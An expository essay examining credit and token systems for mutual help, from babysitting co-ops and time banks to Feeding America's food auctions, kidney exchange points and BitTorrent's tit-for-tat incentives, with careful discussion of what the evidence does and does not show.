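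Cash has other features that most of these experiments leave out. People bring it in from outside, some have far more of it than others, and they can spend it on almost anything. Only Duffy and Puzzello allowed prices to vary and gave tokens a second use, so their tokens were the most like cash. But their participants all started each game with the same number of tokens. They compared these groups with groups that had no tokens, so the experiment can't show whether negotiated prices work better than a fixed price of one token.

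The success of tokens over unrecorded help is therefore a reason to prefer either cash or credits to the goodwill of strangers, particularly in large groups and for large favours, but it is no reason to prefer cash to credits. To compare the two, an experimenter would have to let some groups buy help with their own dollars and others get it with credits they had earned.

### Income, friendship and long membership

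Such an experiment would also need participants with different incomes. In all of these studies, participants who played the same version were paid at the same rate for their points and typically took home between $10 and $30, so nobody had to choose between winning a round and paying the rent. An experimenter could give some participants ten times the budget of others and see whether the richer ones win even when their need is smaller. This would show how budget size affects bidding, but not how a low-paid parent feels about selling her place in the queue.

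The token experiments also prevented participants from talking or finding out who their partner was, because the researchers wanted to study strangers. In most babysitting groups, people know each other and may help a neighbour out of affection or because they would be embarrassed to refuse. Tokens might help cooperation less in such a group than among strangers, or they might harm it more.

The low rate of help without a token, 12.5% in the groups of four, doesn't show that payment destroys goodwill, because these participants had no existing relationship to damage. They may have concluded that someone without tokens was a free rider, or seen no point in helping for nothing when others received tokens. To test whether payment destroys goodwill, researchers would have to introduce credits among people who already do each other favours, then remove the credits and see whether the favours resume.

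The experiments also don't show how a group changes over the years. Participants couldn't recruit new members or trade outside the group, and token balances reset with each new game. Nobody had time to save hundreds of credits and lose interest in earning more. The karma experiment fitted 50 rounds into about 40 minutes. A babysitting group that arranges two evenings a week would take almost six months to reach 50, and by then some households would have moved away or found a grandparent to help.

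## Neighbourhood exchanges: babysitting co-ops, time banks and home swaps

The karma experiment lasted about 40 minutes, whereas the babysitting co-op on Capitol Hill in Washington began in the late 1950s and was still running in 2017. Its history shows what can happen to a credit system when members save credits, leave and rewrite the rules.

### Too little scrip, then too much

The co-op's members were parents who sat for one another's children instead of paying teenagers. Membership grew from 20 families in the early 1960s to over 200 a decade later. Its credits were paper scrip, each piece worth half an hour of babysitting. The best-known account of what went wrong is *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (Sweeney and Sweeney, 1977), written by two members. Richard Sweeney worked on monetary research at the US Treasury.

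Each new family received 20 hours' worth of scrip and had to return the same amount when it left. Every family also paid 14 hours of scrip a year in dues, which rewarded the members who ran the co-op and matched sitters with families. The administrators spent some of the dues, but the co-op kept the rest.

Scrip that the co-op kept was no longer in circulation. If 200 families paid their dues and the co-op kept a quarter of that scrip, it would remove 700 hours a year, and the average family's holding would fall from 20 hours to 16.5 in the first year.

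In the 1970s, families began to run short of scrip and responded by saving it. A former member later joked about how desperate people were for it. A couple with only a few hours left would keep them for an important evening. But families could earn scrip only when others went out, so each family that stayed at home made it harder for the others to earn, which gave them a reason to stay at home too.

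Kash and colleagues' models of credit supply leave out this kind of hoarding, because in them a member who wants a sitter and has a credit always spends it. The Capitol Hill families behaved more like karma bidders saving for an urgent day.

The co-op first tried to solve the problem by ordering every couple to go out at least once every six months. This failed, perhaps because a couple could comply with two four-hour evenings out a year, which would use 8 hours of scrip, less than they owed in dues.

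The co-op then issued more scrip. New families received 30 hours instead of 20, but still had to return only 20 when they left. Couples went out more, and sitters had work again.

The new rule kept adding scrip after the shortage was over. If 40 of the 200 families left each year and 40 new ones replaced them, the co-op would hand out 1,200 hours of scrip a year and take back 800, leaving dues aside. The average family would gain two hours a year, or 20 hours over ten years.

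By the time the Sweeneys' article appeared, the co-op had the opposite problem, with more couples wanting to go out than to sit. The price couldn't rise to attract more sitters because the co-op's constitution fixed it at one piece of scrip per half-hour. In a passage quoted in kitchen table math's *boom and bust* (2011), the Sweeneys complain that few members saw the problem as monetary and most thought other people weren't doing their share.

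That mistake was understandable, because neighbours seem to be at fault when they never go out during a shortage of scrip or never babysit during a surplus. The administrators could have found the real cause by dividing the scrip in circulation by the number of families. They could then have adjusted the dues or the starting allowance to keep the amount per family steady.

### How the co-op became a parable

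The economist Paul Krugman made the co-op famous, notably in a 1998 Slate article. He used it to argue that a recession can be a technical problem with a technical solution rather than a punishment for bad behaviour.

Some of his details differ from the record. He makes each coupon worth an hour instead of half an hour, and says the co-op ordered couples to go out twice a month, twelve times as often as the actual rule required. He also says that "everyone was happy" after the new issue, and gives the later surplus only a sentence. Marginal Revolution's *The baby sitting co-op story, examined in light of the original source* (2011) points out that the economists' solution didn't work out very well.

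Elsewhere in the article, Krugman asks readers to imagine a co-op that lends coupons at interest, and then one whose members want to stay at home all winter and go out all summer. He uses these hypothetical cases to explain central banks and Japan's slump in the 1990s. The real co-op's crisis isn't evidence for either explanation.

The co-op had trouble with too little scrip and different trouble with too much, which is more persuasive evidence that the amount of scrip mattered than a single crisis would be. But there was no second co-op that kept its old rules, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery was due to the new scrip. The story also comes from economists who wanted to make a point about monetary policy. Asad Zaman, who later built a formal model of the co-op, calls the Sweeneys' analysis "intuitive and heuristic". *The Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op* (2007) reports strong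 support for a model of the co-op in laboratory tests, but these can't confirm what happened in Washington.

The co-op survived both crises. It shrank from a peak of about 250 families to 20 by 2008, but members put this down mainly to children growing up before a new generation arrived.

### Time banks and the people who join them

A time bank extends the idea from babysitting to almost any service. An hour of work earns one credit, whether the member spends it weeding or giving legal advice. Edgar Cahn, an American law professor, developed the model in the 1980s, and it reached Britain in 1998. Most time banks have a coordinator who matches members by hand, a task Andersson and colleagues would leave to a computer. Members can usually receive help before earning any credits.

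*The Motivations, Engagement, Satisfaction, Outcomes, and Demographics of Time Bank Participants* (Collom, 2007) reports a 2006 survey of an American time bank with 505 individual members, of whom 233 (46%) responded. The respondents were mostly female, white and highly educated, but had low incomes.

Members had joined the time bank mainly to get services they needed and to act on their values. On a scale from 1 to 4, these motives averaged 3.38 and 3.36, while social motives averaged only 2.32. When Collom asked what members had got out of it, needed services scored 2.59, the largest gap between hope and result for any motive.

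About 75% of respondents wanted to receive more help, and 56% wanted to give more. Yet 59% said their participation was limited because other members didn't call them.

A shortage of credits is an unlikely explanation if members can go into debt. Being busy is more likely, since 83% said it limited them. Almost half said other members were hard to reach. Some members may also have offered services that nobody wanted, in which case more requests for help wouldn't solve the problem.

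Respondents resembled the whole membership in age and sex, but people who answer a long survey about their time bank are probably keener on it than those who don't. The share of all members who wanted more help could be anywhere from about 35%, if every member who didn't answer was content with what they received, to about 88%, if none were.

### How much members trade

Transaction records include members who never answer surveys. *Key Indicators of Time Bank Participation* (Collom, 2012) analysed a time bank's records from 2002 to 2006 in Portland, Maine. In that period, 319 members (including some organisations) exchanged 6,712 hours.

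Most members traded very little. The median member gave and received four hours in total every three months, and 48% only ever dealt with one other member. A list of several hundred members can therefore overstate a time bank's size, since on average only 49 were active in any quarter.

Helping with events and programmes accounted for 48% of the hours, and the social service agency that hosted the time bank gave or received almost 45% of all hours. Much of the activity therefore wasn't neighbours helping neighbours, and for many members the time bank may have been closer to ordinary volunteering with the hours recorded.

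Members were free to run up debts, but few did. When the time bank closed, 42% of members were within two hours of zero, 13% owed more than two hours, and about 45% had three or more unspent hours. The members with the largest debts tended to be organisations that needed more help than they could give.

This is very different from the laboratory groups of Bigoni and colleagues, in which free riders ran up large debts. Those participants were anonymous, whereas a time bank's coordinator knows the members and can talk to someone who only takes. People who want to exploit their neighbours may also be unlikely to join a time bank. The Portland records can't separate these explanations, but they suggest that a time bank should worry at least as much about members who don't spend as about members who don't earn.

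Coordinators and members told Burgess (2014), for *Evaluation of the Cambridgeshire Timebanks*, that many people, especially older ones, held back because they believed they had nothing to offer, and that others liked to give but not to receive. In one fairly affluent new development, members mostly wanted to help older people, but few older people lived there. In another area, many members needed help and struggled to give any.

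Credits can make it easier to ask for help. One member told Burgess that she hated asking, but that after giving some help, "you are owed help and can ask". In Collom's survey, few respondents said they were uncomfortable asking strangers for help, and fewer than 10% preferred only to give. The survey may understate members' reluctance, either because the shyest don't answer surveys or because people find it easier to notice that others don't ask than to admit it about themselves.

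### What an hour costs to arrange

Burgess evaluated four time banks that each received £12,000 a year, mostly to pay a part-time coordinator. One closed after about eight months. By October 2013, the other three had 166 active members, 25 of them organisations, who had exchanged 2,366 hours. Burgess describes these three as thriving, but that seems too favourable for groups that each averaged between 36 and 59 hours a month.

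The funding came to £21 for every hour exchanged, more than three times the minimum wage at the time. That figure excludes free rooms, publicity and council staff time. The hours exchanged also include 379 that members spent attending social events, which may well have benefited them but weren't services to anyone else in the usual sense.

New time banks have to spend money before members start trading, so the average cost per hour may overstate their later costs. At Somersham, the oldest of the three, the cost per hour fell from £34 to £21 between March and October 2013. The hours added in those months cost only about £11.50 each, although about half of them came from social events. Two nearby time banks with volunteer coordinators had very low running costs, and one of them had lasted about two years. But Burgess doubted that the funded time banks could find volunteers to take over.

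The minimum wage may also be the wrong comparison. Burgess cites a typical cost of £340 a week for ten hours of publicly funded care at home, or £34 an hour. A time bank would save the council money if its hours replaced that care. Probably few of the hours did, because members mostly served in a café, gardened, delivered leaflets and met socially. Other services referred some people to the time banks who needed professional care that neighbours couldn't safely provide.

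Burgess tried to measure changes in members' health, income and sense of community. The changes were slight, and many who answered the later questions hadn't answered them on joining. There was also no comparison group, so although more members had jobs at the end, the same might have been true of similar people who hadn't joined a time bank.

Timebanking UK's *Evaluation and Impact of the London Time Bank Network* (2017) is much more positive. It reports that five London time banks cost £306,951 over two years and produced social value of £3,093,886, about ten times as much. The social value figure is the total of the sums of money assigned to each good outcome, such as greater confidence or a new job.

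There are good reasons to doubt that figure. Of the 934 outcomes, 718 were regular volunteering or regular attendance at a community group. Taking part in a time bank largely consists of these activities, and some members might have volunteered elsewhere without it. For most of the other outcomes, members had to remember how they had felt before. Timebanking UK is the national body for time banks, so it has an interest in the result. It mentions a generally high response rate but gives no number.

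The same report counts 5,812 people in 23 London time banks and 25,903 hours in a year. That is fewer than five hours per person, although the hours total excludes five of the time banks.

These exchanges often fail for reasons that have little to do with how they track credits. The Portland time bank closed because its host ran out of grant money. London coordinators attributed failures to reliance on a single funder, too little time to manage exchanges, and the expectation that volunteers could run everything without paid staff. Even if members don't pay each other, a credit system may still need money to pay the coordinator who introduces them.

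### Equal hours and scarce skills

Suppose an accountant can earn £60 an hour and a cleaner charges £20. In a time bank, an hour of the accountant's work earns her one hour of cleaning, but her usual pay for that hour would cover three. She therefore has an incentive to stay out, while the cleaner has an incentive to join, because an hour of cleaning earns an hour of accountancy that would otherwise cost three hours' pay.

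The time bank will therefore tend to attract more people who want accountancy than offer it. If the most valuable services disappear, a credit buys less, which can also give members with moderately valuable skills less reason to offer theirs.

An accountant can also stay in a time bank and offer to bake cakes instead of doing accounts. Perez-Vega and Miguel (2022), in *Time Banks in the United Kingdom*, cite a 2016 study by Juliet Schor and colleagues in which highly skilled members declined to offer services such as coding or legal work and preferred to try manual or creative jobs. Schor's team saw this as a class privilege. The members may also have wanted a change from their paid work.

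In Collom's survey, 38.5% of respondents wanted a service the time bank didn't offer. Home repair was the most common request, followed by housekeeping, car repair, dentistry and yard work. Dentistry fits the argument about scarce skills, but housekeeping doesn't, since it usually pays little. Collom also found that members were more satisfied with the range of services than with anything else he asked about. Valuing everyone's hours equally doesn't seem to have left this time bank without useful skills, at least for the members who stayed and answered.

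One reason may be that the accountant's choice is unusually simple. A retired plumber may have no paid work to give up, and an employee on a fixed salary can't sell an extra hour on Sunday. Cahn expected time banks to appeal most to people the labour market undervalues, such as carers, retired people and those out of work. They lose little by accepting the same rate as everyone else.

Supporters also reply that equality is the purpose of a time bank. Cahn argues that market prices reward scarcity and so undervalue things that nearly everyone can do, such as caring for a relative or being a good neighbour. According to Perez-Vega and Miguel, equal treatment of all contributions is one of the main attractions for members. Someone who has been told for years that her time is worth very little may care more about this than about cheap legal advice.

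That is a good answer to the objection that equal hours are inefficient, if members know what they are giving up. It is less help to a member who needs a boiler repaired. A group that cares most about getting such repairs can choose a local exchange trading system (LETS), in which members trade in a local currency at rates closer to market value, but this brings back the differences in pay that time banks try to remove.

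### Swapping homes and hosting for free

Home-swapping sites have less reason to value all homes equally, because few people feel insulted when a large house by the sea is valued more highly than a small flat. On HomeExchange, the number of points per night depends on features such as the home's size and location. Members earn points by lending their homes and spend them on staying in other people's, so two families don't have to want each other's homes or travel at the same time.

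Homes also suit credits because an owner who is away gives up little by lending hers. If she rented it out for £100 a night and lost £30 to commission and tax, she would have £70 towards a similar home that costs £100. If swaps are free of commission and tax, a night of hosting earns her a full night elsewhere. The advantage shrinks if she pays a high membership fee or can't find a home for the dates she wants. She also can't spend credits on other travel costs, such as a train ticket.

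Couchsurfing, which helps travellers stay with local people, has no credits. Hosts can't charge, and guests don't have to host anyone in return. It relies on reputation instead, and hosts and guests write public references for each other. A traveller with excellent references could stay for free for years and never offer anyone a bed. In a babysitting co-op that would be free riding, but a Couchsurfing host who enjoys meeting travellers may feel that a good conversation is enough in return.

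It would be hard to tell from user reviews whether free hosting works better than paid hosting. Sociable hosts may choose Couchsurfing and hosts who need the income may choose a rental site, so any difference in how guests feel could come from the hosts rather than the payment. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar hosts to receive cash, points or nothing. Free hosting also has costs, and in 2020 Couchsurfing began charging many of its members a subscription, although hosts still received no payment from guests.

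### Do rewards drive out goodwill?

If payment makes people less willing to help out of kindness, credits might do the same. *Promoting Late-Life Volunteering With Timebanking* (Lu, Chui and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this in Hong Kong. The researchers recruited volunteers aged 50 or over through community centres. Those in three districts earned a credit for each hour, while those in three others volunteered as usual. The analysis covers 116 people with credits and 114 without.

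After a year, volunteers with credits had increased their volunteering by 1.37 hours a week more than the comparison group. This is a large effect, since both groups had started at about 1.8 hours, but the margin of error runs from 0.2 to 2.5 hours. Credits didn't raise the share of people who volunteered, so they seem to have worked by encouraging existing volunteers to do more.

If rewards had seriously damaged goodwill, hours should have fallen. But Lu and colleagues did not randomly assign people to groups, and 35% of recruits in the credit group dropped out, compared with 25% in the other group. If people who disliked the rewards were more likely to leave, the results would make the scheme look better than it was. The study also took place during the pandemic, when restrictions could have affected some districts or centres more than others.

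Lu and colleagues also found that people who used rewards themselves volunteered about two more hours a week than those who didn't. This doesn't show that using rewards made them volunteer more, because people who volunteer more have more credits to spend.

Volunteers could exchange their credits for day trips, biscuits and restaurant coupons, at HK$20 (about US$2.60) per hour, but not for help from other members. The study is therefore better evidence about small gifts than about exchange between neighbours. Some volunteers in the discussion groups said they hadn't claimed their rewards because they wanted to protect their original reasons for volunteering, and others worried about looking greedy. So some people do fear that a reward will spoil a good deed, but they can leave credits unclaimed more easily than they can refuse cash from a neighbour.

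Collom asked respondents whether they would stay if the time bank abolished credits and everyone volunteered. About 47% said they were somewhat or very likely to stay, 29.5% a little likely, and 23.5% not at all likely. Many members therefore have motives besides the credits, but a time bank that relied on goodwill alone might lose many of its members. About 44% had at least once helped someone without claiming the credits they were due, so keeping a record hadn't stopped them from giving freely.

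These answers are people's predictions of their own behaviour, and people who dislike counting favours probably hadn't joined. Neither study compares credits with cash. A volunteer who would welcome HK$20 as a token of thanks might be offended if it were presented as a wage.

Members can also prefer credits to cash for reasons unrelated to goodwill. One Cambridgeshire coordinator told Burgess that people liked having no money involved, and that another incentive was being able to help through the time bank without affecting their state benefits.

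## Food banks and hospitals that trade in credits

Food banks and some hospitals trade in credits instead of money. A member who gives up on a time bank can pay a gardener, but a hospital can't legally buy a kidney for a patient. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food across the United States, could sell the food to local food banks, but it chooses not to because the food banks that are best at raising money would get the most. Economists have studied both systems in far more detail than any babysitting co-op.

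### How food banks bid for donations

Feeding America distributes about 300 million pounds of food a year to some 210 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Until 2005, it offered each truckload to the food bank at the head of a queue, the one that had received the least food relative to the number of poor people in its area. That food bank had four to six hours to accept or refuse the load, and a load it refused still counted against it.

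Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, explains why this worked badly. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food that food banks received and knew little about the rest. It once offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Prendergast, an economist, served on the committee that designed a replacement, the Choice System, which began in July 2005. Its credits are called shares, and it works like this:

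1. Each food bank starts with shares in proportion to its Goal Factor, a measure of how many poor people live in its area.
2. Feeding America lists the available truckloads online at least two hours before each auction. Auctions close at noon and 4 pm on weekdays.
3. Food banks submit sealed bids. The highest bidder pays its bid and collects the food at its own expense.
4. At midnight, Feeding America returns the day's spent shares to all the food banks, again in proportion to Goal Factor.

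If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, a food bank with 2% of the total Goal Factor receives 200 of them, whether or not it bought anything. When the yearly supply of food rises by 5%, Feeding America also issues 5% more shares to keep prices steady, a rule the Capitol Hill babysitting co-op did not have.

The Choice System is close to the karma mechanism, and Elokda and colleagues cite it as a rare case of karma in practice. But food banks mostly don't earn their shares by giving. They do earn shares when they auction their own surplus, receiving the winner's shares minus a 10% tax. Food banks sell about 12 million pounds of food a year this way, though some consider it unfriendly to charge for food they could give away. The system is therefore a good test of whether credits can direct goods to the members who want them most, but it provides only weak evidence about whether credits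 persuade members to give.

Several rules protect small food banks. Sealed bids prevent a large food bank from assigning someone to outbid the others at the last second. Small food banks can bid jointly and split a truckload. Those with a below-median Goal Factor can also borrow shares without interest, and then repay the debt with at least half of the shares they receive each night. Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2016) shows that they borrow mainly for expensive food, with loads bought using borrowed shares costing 4.7 times as much per pound as others. Borrowing was involved in 4% of winning bids in the first 18 months and about 11% from 2008 to 2011.

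Bids can also be negative, down to −2,000 shares, so a food bank can receive shares for taking a load nobody wants. Donors want their warehouses cleared, and under the queue Feeding America had to pressure food banks to take such food. Fresh produce is excluded from negative bids because there is so much of it that, on some days, the food banks as a group might have received more shares than they spent. Feeding America would then have had to take shares away from everyone at midnight. Negative prices fell from 11% of loads in the first two years to 5% in 2010 and 2011. But some food remained hard to place, since 43% of the loads with negative prices went at the −2,000 limit and 27% of produce loads went for zero shares.

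### What food banks chose

The queue treated every pound of food as equal, but the bids show that food banks value some foods far more than others. Between 2005 and 2011, the shares that bought one pound of cereal could buy 49 pounds of produce. A share bought three or four pounds of food on average, but at least 100 pounds in a quarter of auctions and two pounds or less in a tenth. Food banks get so many vegetables from other donors that one more truckload is worth little to them, so low bids don't necessarily mean they dislike vegetables.

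The food banks also differed in what they wanted. Prendergast divides them into those that bought more expensive food than average and those that bought less expensive food. The table shows what each group would buy in a year, in millions of pounds by weight, if both spent the same proportion of their shares.

| | Cheap food | Expensive food |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives the same mix, as under the queue | 1.91 | 0.57 |
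| Food banks that favour expensive food | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| Food banks that favour cheap food | 2.30 | 0.51 |

The food banks that favoured expensive food left more of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the rest. Food banks that favoured cheap food got 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food than they would have under an equal division.

Prendergast calls these food banks "food poor" and concludes that the system redistributed food to the neediest areas. That is plausible, since a food bank with full shelves has little use for another load of potatoes. But he couldn't see what was on their shelves, so he inferred which ones were food poor from what they bought.

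Large food banks now get less food per poor person than small ones. A food bank with twice the Goal Factor of another received twice as much food under the queue, but receives only about 35% more under the Choice System, because larger food banks spend more shares per pound of food and leave more shares unspent. This is fair if they have better access to other donors, as Prendergast argues, but pounds of food alone are not enough to judge whether it is fair.

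The food bank directors seem satisfied. John Arnold, a member of the design committee, opposed markets and had told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." But he became one of the system's most enthusiastic users. A committee set up to hear complaints about unfairness had never met by the time Prendergast wrote.

The basic rules were still the same in late 2025. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) describes a Missouri food bank that wins a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but loses a truckload of baby formula to a New York food bank that bids 40,000, more than the Missouri food bank has in its account. Baby food had been cheaper per pound than snacks from 2005 to 2011, but a government shutdown had disrupted programmes that provide formula to families, and the price responded to the shortage, as it should. However,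 when need determines the size of each budget, a food bank that serves a big city can save enough to outbid a smaller one for a truckload that both urgently want.

### How much of the improvement is due to credits?

Food donations also rose, from 200–220 million pounds a year before the change to 350–370 million pounds a year from 2006 to 2011. Feeding America could place food faster, so it could accept donations it would once have refused, and donors had more reason to offer them.

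The timing supports this explanation. Supply had been flat for years, then reached 192 million pounds in the first seven months of the Choice System, compared with about 140 million in the same part of a normal year. But there was no second charity that kept its queue to compare it with, and Hurricane Katrina may have brought in extra donations during those months. Katrina can't easily explain why supply stayed high for years afterwards, but a change in how Feeding America sought donations could. Prendergast also accepts that some of the food would have reached poor people by another route. There is also no record of what kinds of food came in before 2005, so the extra pounds may have been worth less than average.

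A simulation can avoid these problems by applying both systems to the same food banks. In *Choice by Design*, the economist Sam Altmann used 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017 to estimate what each food bank needed at each moment, then simulated the old queue. The Choice System's advantage over the queue was equivalent to 32.7% more food, and about 88% of food banks gained. Under the queue, food banks didn't know when they would next get an offer, so they were about three times as willing to accept whatever came up, and they took food that others could have used better.

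The estimated gain depends heavily on the model. An earlier version of Altmann's paper put it at 17.1%. Prendergast's 2016 estimate is equivalent to about 260 million pounds of food a year, nearly as much as the system itself allocated. All three estimates favour the auctions, but they give a designer little idea of how much another charity would gain.

Bidding accounts for only part of the improvement. Altmann attributes 36% of it to letting food banks signal how much they want each load, and 48% to offering the day's loads together instead of one at a time. A charity might therefore do better by letting its members choose from a daily list, even without credits. How much better is unclear, because Altmann measured the effect of the list among food banks that were already bidding.

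Whether Feeding America could have kept central control and used a better formula depends on how long the differences between food banks last. A planner could learn that one food bank always needs cereal, but not that another's fridges filled up yesterday. In his 2016 paper, Prendergast attributes over 80% of the gain to lasting differences, but in his 2017 article, which looks at purchases over two-month periods, he says that much of the value comes from temporary ones. Altmann's results support the later view, since changes in food banks' stocks explain 93% of the variation in bidding that the model can't otherwise account for. If the later view is right, no fixed formula could do what the credit system does.

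All these comparisons are with the queue rather than with real prices. Feeding America could have charged food banks cash and returned the money each night in proportion to need. Food banks that left shares unspent under the credit system could then have used the cash for trucks or wages. But food banks with generous donors could also have added their own money to their bids, which the committee wanted to prevent. Some food banks do charge money. In Chicago, pantries pay their regional food bank subsidised prices for some items.

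### Why hospitals keep their easy pairs

Some kidney patients have a relative or friend willing to donate a kidney that the patient's body would reject. In a kidney exchange, such patients swap donors. By blood type alone, a type O donor can give to anyone, but a type O patient can receive only from a type O donor. A type A patient with a type O donor is therefore easy to match, while a type O patient with a type A donor is hard to match.

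Suppose a hospital has two easy-to-match patient-donor pairs, and each patient can receive a kidney from the other's donor. If the hospital arranges the swap itself, both patients get a kidney. If it sends both pairs to a national pool, each patient has an 80% chance of a match, so the hospital expects 1.6 transplants for its own patients. But in the pool, each easy-to-match pair could swap with a hard-to-match pair that would otherwise go without, for a total of four transplants. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and puts the total at just under three in a more realistic model. Either way, a hospital that does its best for its own patients arranges the swap itself, and the pool loses the pairs most useful for matching others.

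Records of every American kidney transplant from 2008 to 2014, combined with those of the three largest exchange platforms, show that about 62% of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital, outside those platforms. In these, 22.8% of type O donors gave to patients who weren't type O. At the National Kidney Registry, the largest platform, only 6.5% did, and about half of those kidneys went to patients who react against nearly all donors and may have had no other option. Almost none of the kidneys in the single-hospital exchanges went to such patients.

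If each misdirected kidney meant one fewer transplant, hospitals could have carried out about 250 more transplants over the whole period by matching as well as the registry did. This estimate counts only the most obvious waste. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how many extra transplants each kind of pair makes possible and how large a pool has to be to work well. Almost every hospital's own pool was far too small. Moving all exchanges into large pools would add at least 200 transplants a year, and probably closer to 500, to the existing total of about 800.

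Better rewards would recover only part of this. Of the hospitals that carried out exchanges, 59% didn't use the registry, and many of these were small hospitals that could rarely find matches on their own. Cost may have put them off. The registry charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant, and hospitals also had to pay for extra tests and staff time. Agarwal and colleagues put the value of a transplant at over $1 million, far more than these costs, but most of that value goes to patients and insurers. The researchers therefore recommend subsidies or a legal duty to take part, as well as credits.

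### Credits for kidneys

Agarwal and colleagues propose giving a hospital points for the extra transplants its pairs make possible, with a small adjustment. In the simplest version, an easy pair earns two points, a pair with matching blood types earns one and a hard pair earns none, and the hospital gives up one point for each transplant its patients receive. The hospital with two easy pairs would earn four points. It could use two for those patients and two for patients in hard pairs, getting four transplants from the pool instead of the two it could arrange itself.

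For years, kidney exchange platforms had only a crude form of credit, in which a hospital that brought in a donor willing to give to a stranger received a kidney for a patient without a donor. The registry then introduced its Center Liquidity Contribution programme to encourage hospitals to submit easy-to-match pairs as well. Points pass between the registry and a hospital when it arranges a match, so the hospital's past contributions count in its favour.

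Accounts differ on how the registry sets the points. Ashlagi and colleagues say that the programme rewards hospitals for their marginal contribution, as the theory recommends. Agarwal and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, it doesn't. Itai Ashlagi co-wrote both papers, so the rules may have changed in between, or one description may be less precise. This matters because hospitals are still better off keeping an easy-to-match pair to themselves if the programme gives too few points for it.

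Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether the programme makes hospitals submit more easy pairs. A comparison over time wouldn't settle it, because other things have changed too. The National Kidney Registry (2024) reports that the median wait for type O patients fell from 3.4 months to 2.5, and attributes this to compatible pairs, in which the patient could have taken the donor's kidney directly but joined the exchange anyway. These pairs bring in more O donors, as a successful credit programme would. In July 2025, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, also began a mandatory six-year trial of a new way to pay kidney transplant hospitals, and it revised the rules in 2026. If hospitals now start to submit more easy pairs, it will be hard to tell whether credits, payments or something else caused the increase.

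Ashlagi and colleagues used the registry's data to simulate a different scheme, the lowest-balance rule. In their version, a hospital loses a token when it brings an easy pair and gains one when its hard pair gets a match. The hospital with the fewest tokens has therefore contributed the most, and its hard pair goes first.

On average, an easy pair in the data could be matched with very few hard pairs, though more than one. Balances still stayed close to their starting point, even though the hospitals differed greatly in size and in their mix of pairs. This supports the two-candidate result, whose proof assumes identical members. But the simulated hospitals don't decide which pairs to submit, so the result shows only that the ledger could stay balanced, not that it would change what hospitals do. Balances could become unstable if hospitals work only with certain partners, as Sentenac and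 colleagues showed.

Hajaj and colleagues proposed a credit mechanism in 2015 that carries credits from one round of matching to the next, so that hospitals have a reason to reveal all their pairs. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, it rewards a hospital for the number of pairs it submits, whatever their type. This is simple, and the platform doesn't have to estimate what each pair is worth. But a hospital gets as much credit for a hard pair that helps nobody else as for an easy pair that makes two transplants possible. The credit is therefore smallest, relative to a pair's value, for the easy pairs that hospitals most want to keep.

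### Why strangers would find this harder

Food banks are unusually well suited to credits. Over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that loses an auction can expect another chance soon. Food banks also expect to keep dealing with one another indefinitely, and Prendergast considers both conditions essential. Food bank staff bid as part of their job and practised for three months before the system started, while the online participants in the karma experiment had only a few practice rounds.

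Hospitals also deal with one another for years, but the credits a hospital earns by sending two easy pairs to the pool will help somebody other than the patients in those pairs. Each of those patients faces a 20% risk of no match, and a surgeon could reasonably object. An earlier proposal by Ashlagi and Alvin Roth would protect such patients by allowing only exchanges that include every patient a hospital could have matched by itself. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this rule may be inefficient when pairs arrive over time.

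In both schemes, a central organisation knows every member and records every exchange it arranges. This makes fake accounts almost useless. A food bank that split itself in two would get no more shares, because its shares depend on the poverty of the area it serves, and a hospital can't invent a patient who needs surgery. But the registry can't see the pairs that a hospital keeps to itself, so it has to make sharing worthwhile rather than simply punish hospitals that hold back.

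An open group of strangers would have trouble copying the Choice System in particular, because it gives credits to every member every night. If anyone could join under any name and receive an equal share of the spent credits, a person with ten accounts would collect ten shares without providing anything. Such a group would have to check identities or give credits only to members who had provided something.

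## File-sharing networks that track uploads and downloads

File-sharing networks lack almost everything that helps credits work among food banks. Their members are strangers who can join under any name, and their computers send files directly to one another. Copying a file doesn't use it up, so the scarce resource is upload capacity, which members provide by leaving their computers on and giving up part of their internet connections.

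### Gnutella, which kept no score

Members of Gnutella could download from one another without offering anything, and nobody recorded who uploaded and who downloaded. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, monitored the network for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files. Among the computers that shared files, the top 1% gave nearly half of all answers to searches. About 63% of the computers that shared files never answered a search in the sample, most likely because nobody wanted what they had.

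Adar and Huberman couldn't trace downloads, so these figures show only who contributed, and some of the 70% may have hardly used the network. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) put the share of free riders at 85% and reported that performance was getting worse, though other researchers measured a fall in free riding at about the same time.

*Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2007) describes two early attempts to reward sharing as disappointing. Kazaa gave priority to members who shared, but members could fake their priority. Mojo Nation had its own currency, which proved cumbersome.

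### How BitTorrent's tit for tat works

BitTorrent relies on direct reciprocity. Everyone who wants a particular file joins a swarm, the group of computers sharing it, and its members exchange the file in small pieces. This largely solves Jevons's coincidence problem, because any two members who are still downloading probably each have a piece the other needs.

Each member's program works like this:

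1. It asks a server called a tracker for a list of other members, usually up to 50.
2. Every ten seconds, it checks who has recently sent it data fastest, and it uploads to the top few.
3. It divides its upload capacity equally among the members it is serving.
4. Every 30 seconds, it picks another member at random and uploads to that one too, whatever it has received in return.

The random slot gives newcomers their first pieces to trade and helps programs find better partners. (Some versions have two such slots.)

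Members who already have the whole file, called seeders, need nothing back when they upload, so tit for tat gives them no reason to stay online and no way to recognise free riders. Early versions of the software made seeders serve whoever downloaded fastest, while in later versions seeders choose at random.

### Uploading less, or nothing at all

A partner gets a slot by being among the fastest senders, and gets nothing extra for sending more than that requires. Piatek and colleagues calculated that a member sending each partner 100 kilobytes a second could cut its rate to 15 and be only about 1% less likely to get data back. Cutting the rate from 15 to 10 would lower the chance by roughly 40%. A selfish member should therefore send each partner just enough to keep the slot and use the rest of its capacity to win slots from other partners.

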